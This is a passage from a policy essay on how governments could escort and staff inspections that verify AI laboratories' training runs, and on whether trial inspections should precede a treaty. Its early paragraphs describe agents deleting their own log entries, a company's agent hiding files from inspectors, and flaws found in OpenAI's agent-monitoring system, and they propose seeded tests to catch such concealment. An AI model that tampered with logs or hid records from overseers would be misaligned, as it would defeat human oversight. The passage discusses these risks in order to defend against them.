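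Agents should not be able to edit the logs either. Even a company that monitors its agents may miss something. Bot Mutiny reports that in a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected the system in use. A rehearsal could have one agent try, under supervision, to delete its own entry from the job log.

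Agents could also help the inspectors search a company's records for possible violations, since a small team could not read millions of log entries itself. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors direct the company's own agents, or outside ones they trust, to do this. But a company's agent could keep files from the inspectors, just as an escort who filters documents could. Before relying on it, the inspectors could add a few false records of forbidden runs to a copy of the logs and count how many the agent finds.

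### Who would escort the inspectors

An escort team of three could cover the main skills. Its head would need to know the agreement and be able to negotiate. A technical adviser would need recent experience of large training runs to tell whether a redacted log still contains the information the inspectors need. An information security specialist would check the inspectors' equipment, supervise their access to company computers and review the notes they want to take away.

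National AI institutes are an obvious source for the technical adviser. Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members of an international network of such bodies (UK AISI, 2026), namely Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not on the list, so a Chinese host service would have to come from outside the network.

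Belonging to the network does not give an institute the power to enter a laboratory. Britain founded its institute without legal powers over companies, and the American centre tests models under agreements with developers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. None of these arrangements provides the legal backing that British chemical escorts have, and a government would have to pass a similar law before its escorts could open a locked server room.

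The simplest arrangement would probably be for an office that already escorts chemical inspectors to lead the team and for the AI institute to supply the adviser. Britain divides the work in a similar way at chemical plants. The escort office already knows how to check a mandate and settle a dispute over access, so the institute would not have to learn this from scratch.

In a short research project in 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues compared inspection arrangements in past arms control agreements. Their paper, *Who Watches?*, recommends that governments oversee their own laboratories first, while states lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate. Officials would then already know the laboratories well when they had to escort foreign inspectors. However, laboratory staff might hesitate to confide in an escort who had inspected them the year before.

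Escorts would learn the secrets of several competing companies, so they need strict rules. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. One member of the METR team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. An escort service should also ban shareholdings, and require a waiting period before escorts join a company they have visited. It could use codenames for unreleased models, as METR does. Security clearances can take months, so the service would have to recruit well before the first inspection.

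Role-play should use situations that a law or a manual cannot settle. For example, an inspector wants to read the code that started a training run, and the company's lawyer refuses. The escort might propose that the inspector read only the job script, on the company's screen, with the settings hidden. An observer who knows what the code contains would then judge whether the inspector learned enough and whether the company revealed a secret. The players should repeat the scene with a violation hidden in the job script, because an escort who protects every secret may also conceal a violation.

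### How many escorts

Suppose a country receives 20 inspections a year, each needing three escorts for six days:

20 × 3 × 6 = 360 person-days

Twenty inspections a year is plausible for a country with several large developers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. At that rate, a little over two per facility, 20 inspections would cover about nine sites.

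Escorts work in teams of three and inspections may overlap, so two people would not be enough, even though one escort working 200 days a year and a part-time colleague could in theory handle the total workload. Six trained escorts could cover two inspections at once. Each would work on ten a year, which is enough to stay in practice, and could spend the rest of their time preparing laboratories or working for the institute.

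| Assumption | Person-days a year | Equivalent in full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Six days per inspection | 360 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus five days of preparation by two officials for each inspection and 15 days of training for six escorts | 650 | 3.3 |
| Eleven weeks per inspection, without preparation or training | 3,300 | 16.5 |

The size of the escort service a country needs depends far more on the length of each visit than on anything else. Six days may be enough to check one training run against its logs. If inspectors needed as long as METR spent at Anthropic, the country would need a much larger service, and technical advisers would be hard to find because AI companies want to hire the same people.

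### Should trials begin before a treaty?

Governments and laboratories could hold trial inspections now, as states did at chemical plants before they finished the CWC. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that early research and government action can make later agreements cheaper and reduce security concerns. Negotiators would also learn from the trials which rules fail. For example, if a willing laboratory cannot explain a 13 per cent gap within a week, a treaty that gives inspectors three days to check such a gap needs changing.

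Six American companies signed September's voluntary accord on safety audits, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. One of these auditors could play the inspector in a practice inspection lasting a few days, with officials from an AI institute as escorts and no foreign government involved.

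Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about auditing and verification is premature because companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that others could clearly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A trial built around claims that cannot be clearly checked could produce an official-looking report that reassures people without good reason.

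Her objection is much weaker for a training run. The number of chips, the hours they ran and the number of tokens are ordinary facts, and an outsider could show that a laboratory's account of them is wrong. Trials could start with these facts and leave judgments about a model's safety until researchers agree on how to make them.

Assessors in voluntary trials may also be too lenient. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of several developers in which METR offered companies a "silent exit option" and avoided inviting striking comparisons between them. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main findings. It says its work depends on good relations with the companies. If companies can quietly leave a series of trials, the results will make laboratories look better prepared than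 they are, because the worst prepared have the most reason to leave.

Trial inspections also take up the time of engineers the company would rather have building models, and they expose some secrets before any rival has promised to do the same. Both problems would be smaller if the first trial covered a training run that ended two years earlier, because competitors would mostly have moved past its methods. The organisers could hide one undeclared job in the logs and give the inspectors three days to find it. They should agree beforehand to publish every fault in the procedure, and the company could correct factual errors in the report but not veto it.
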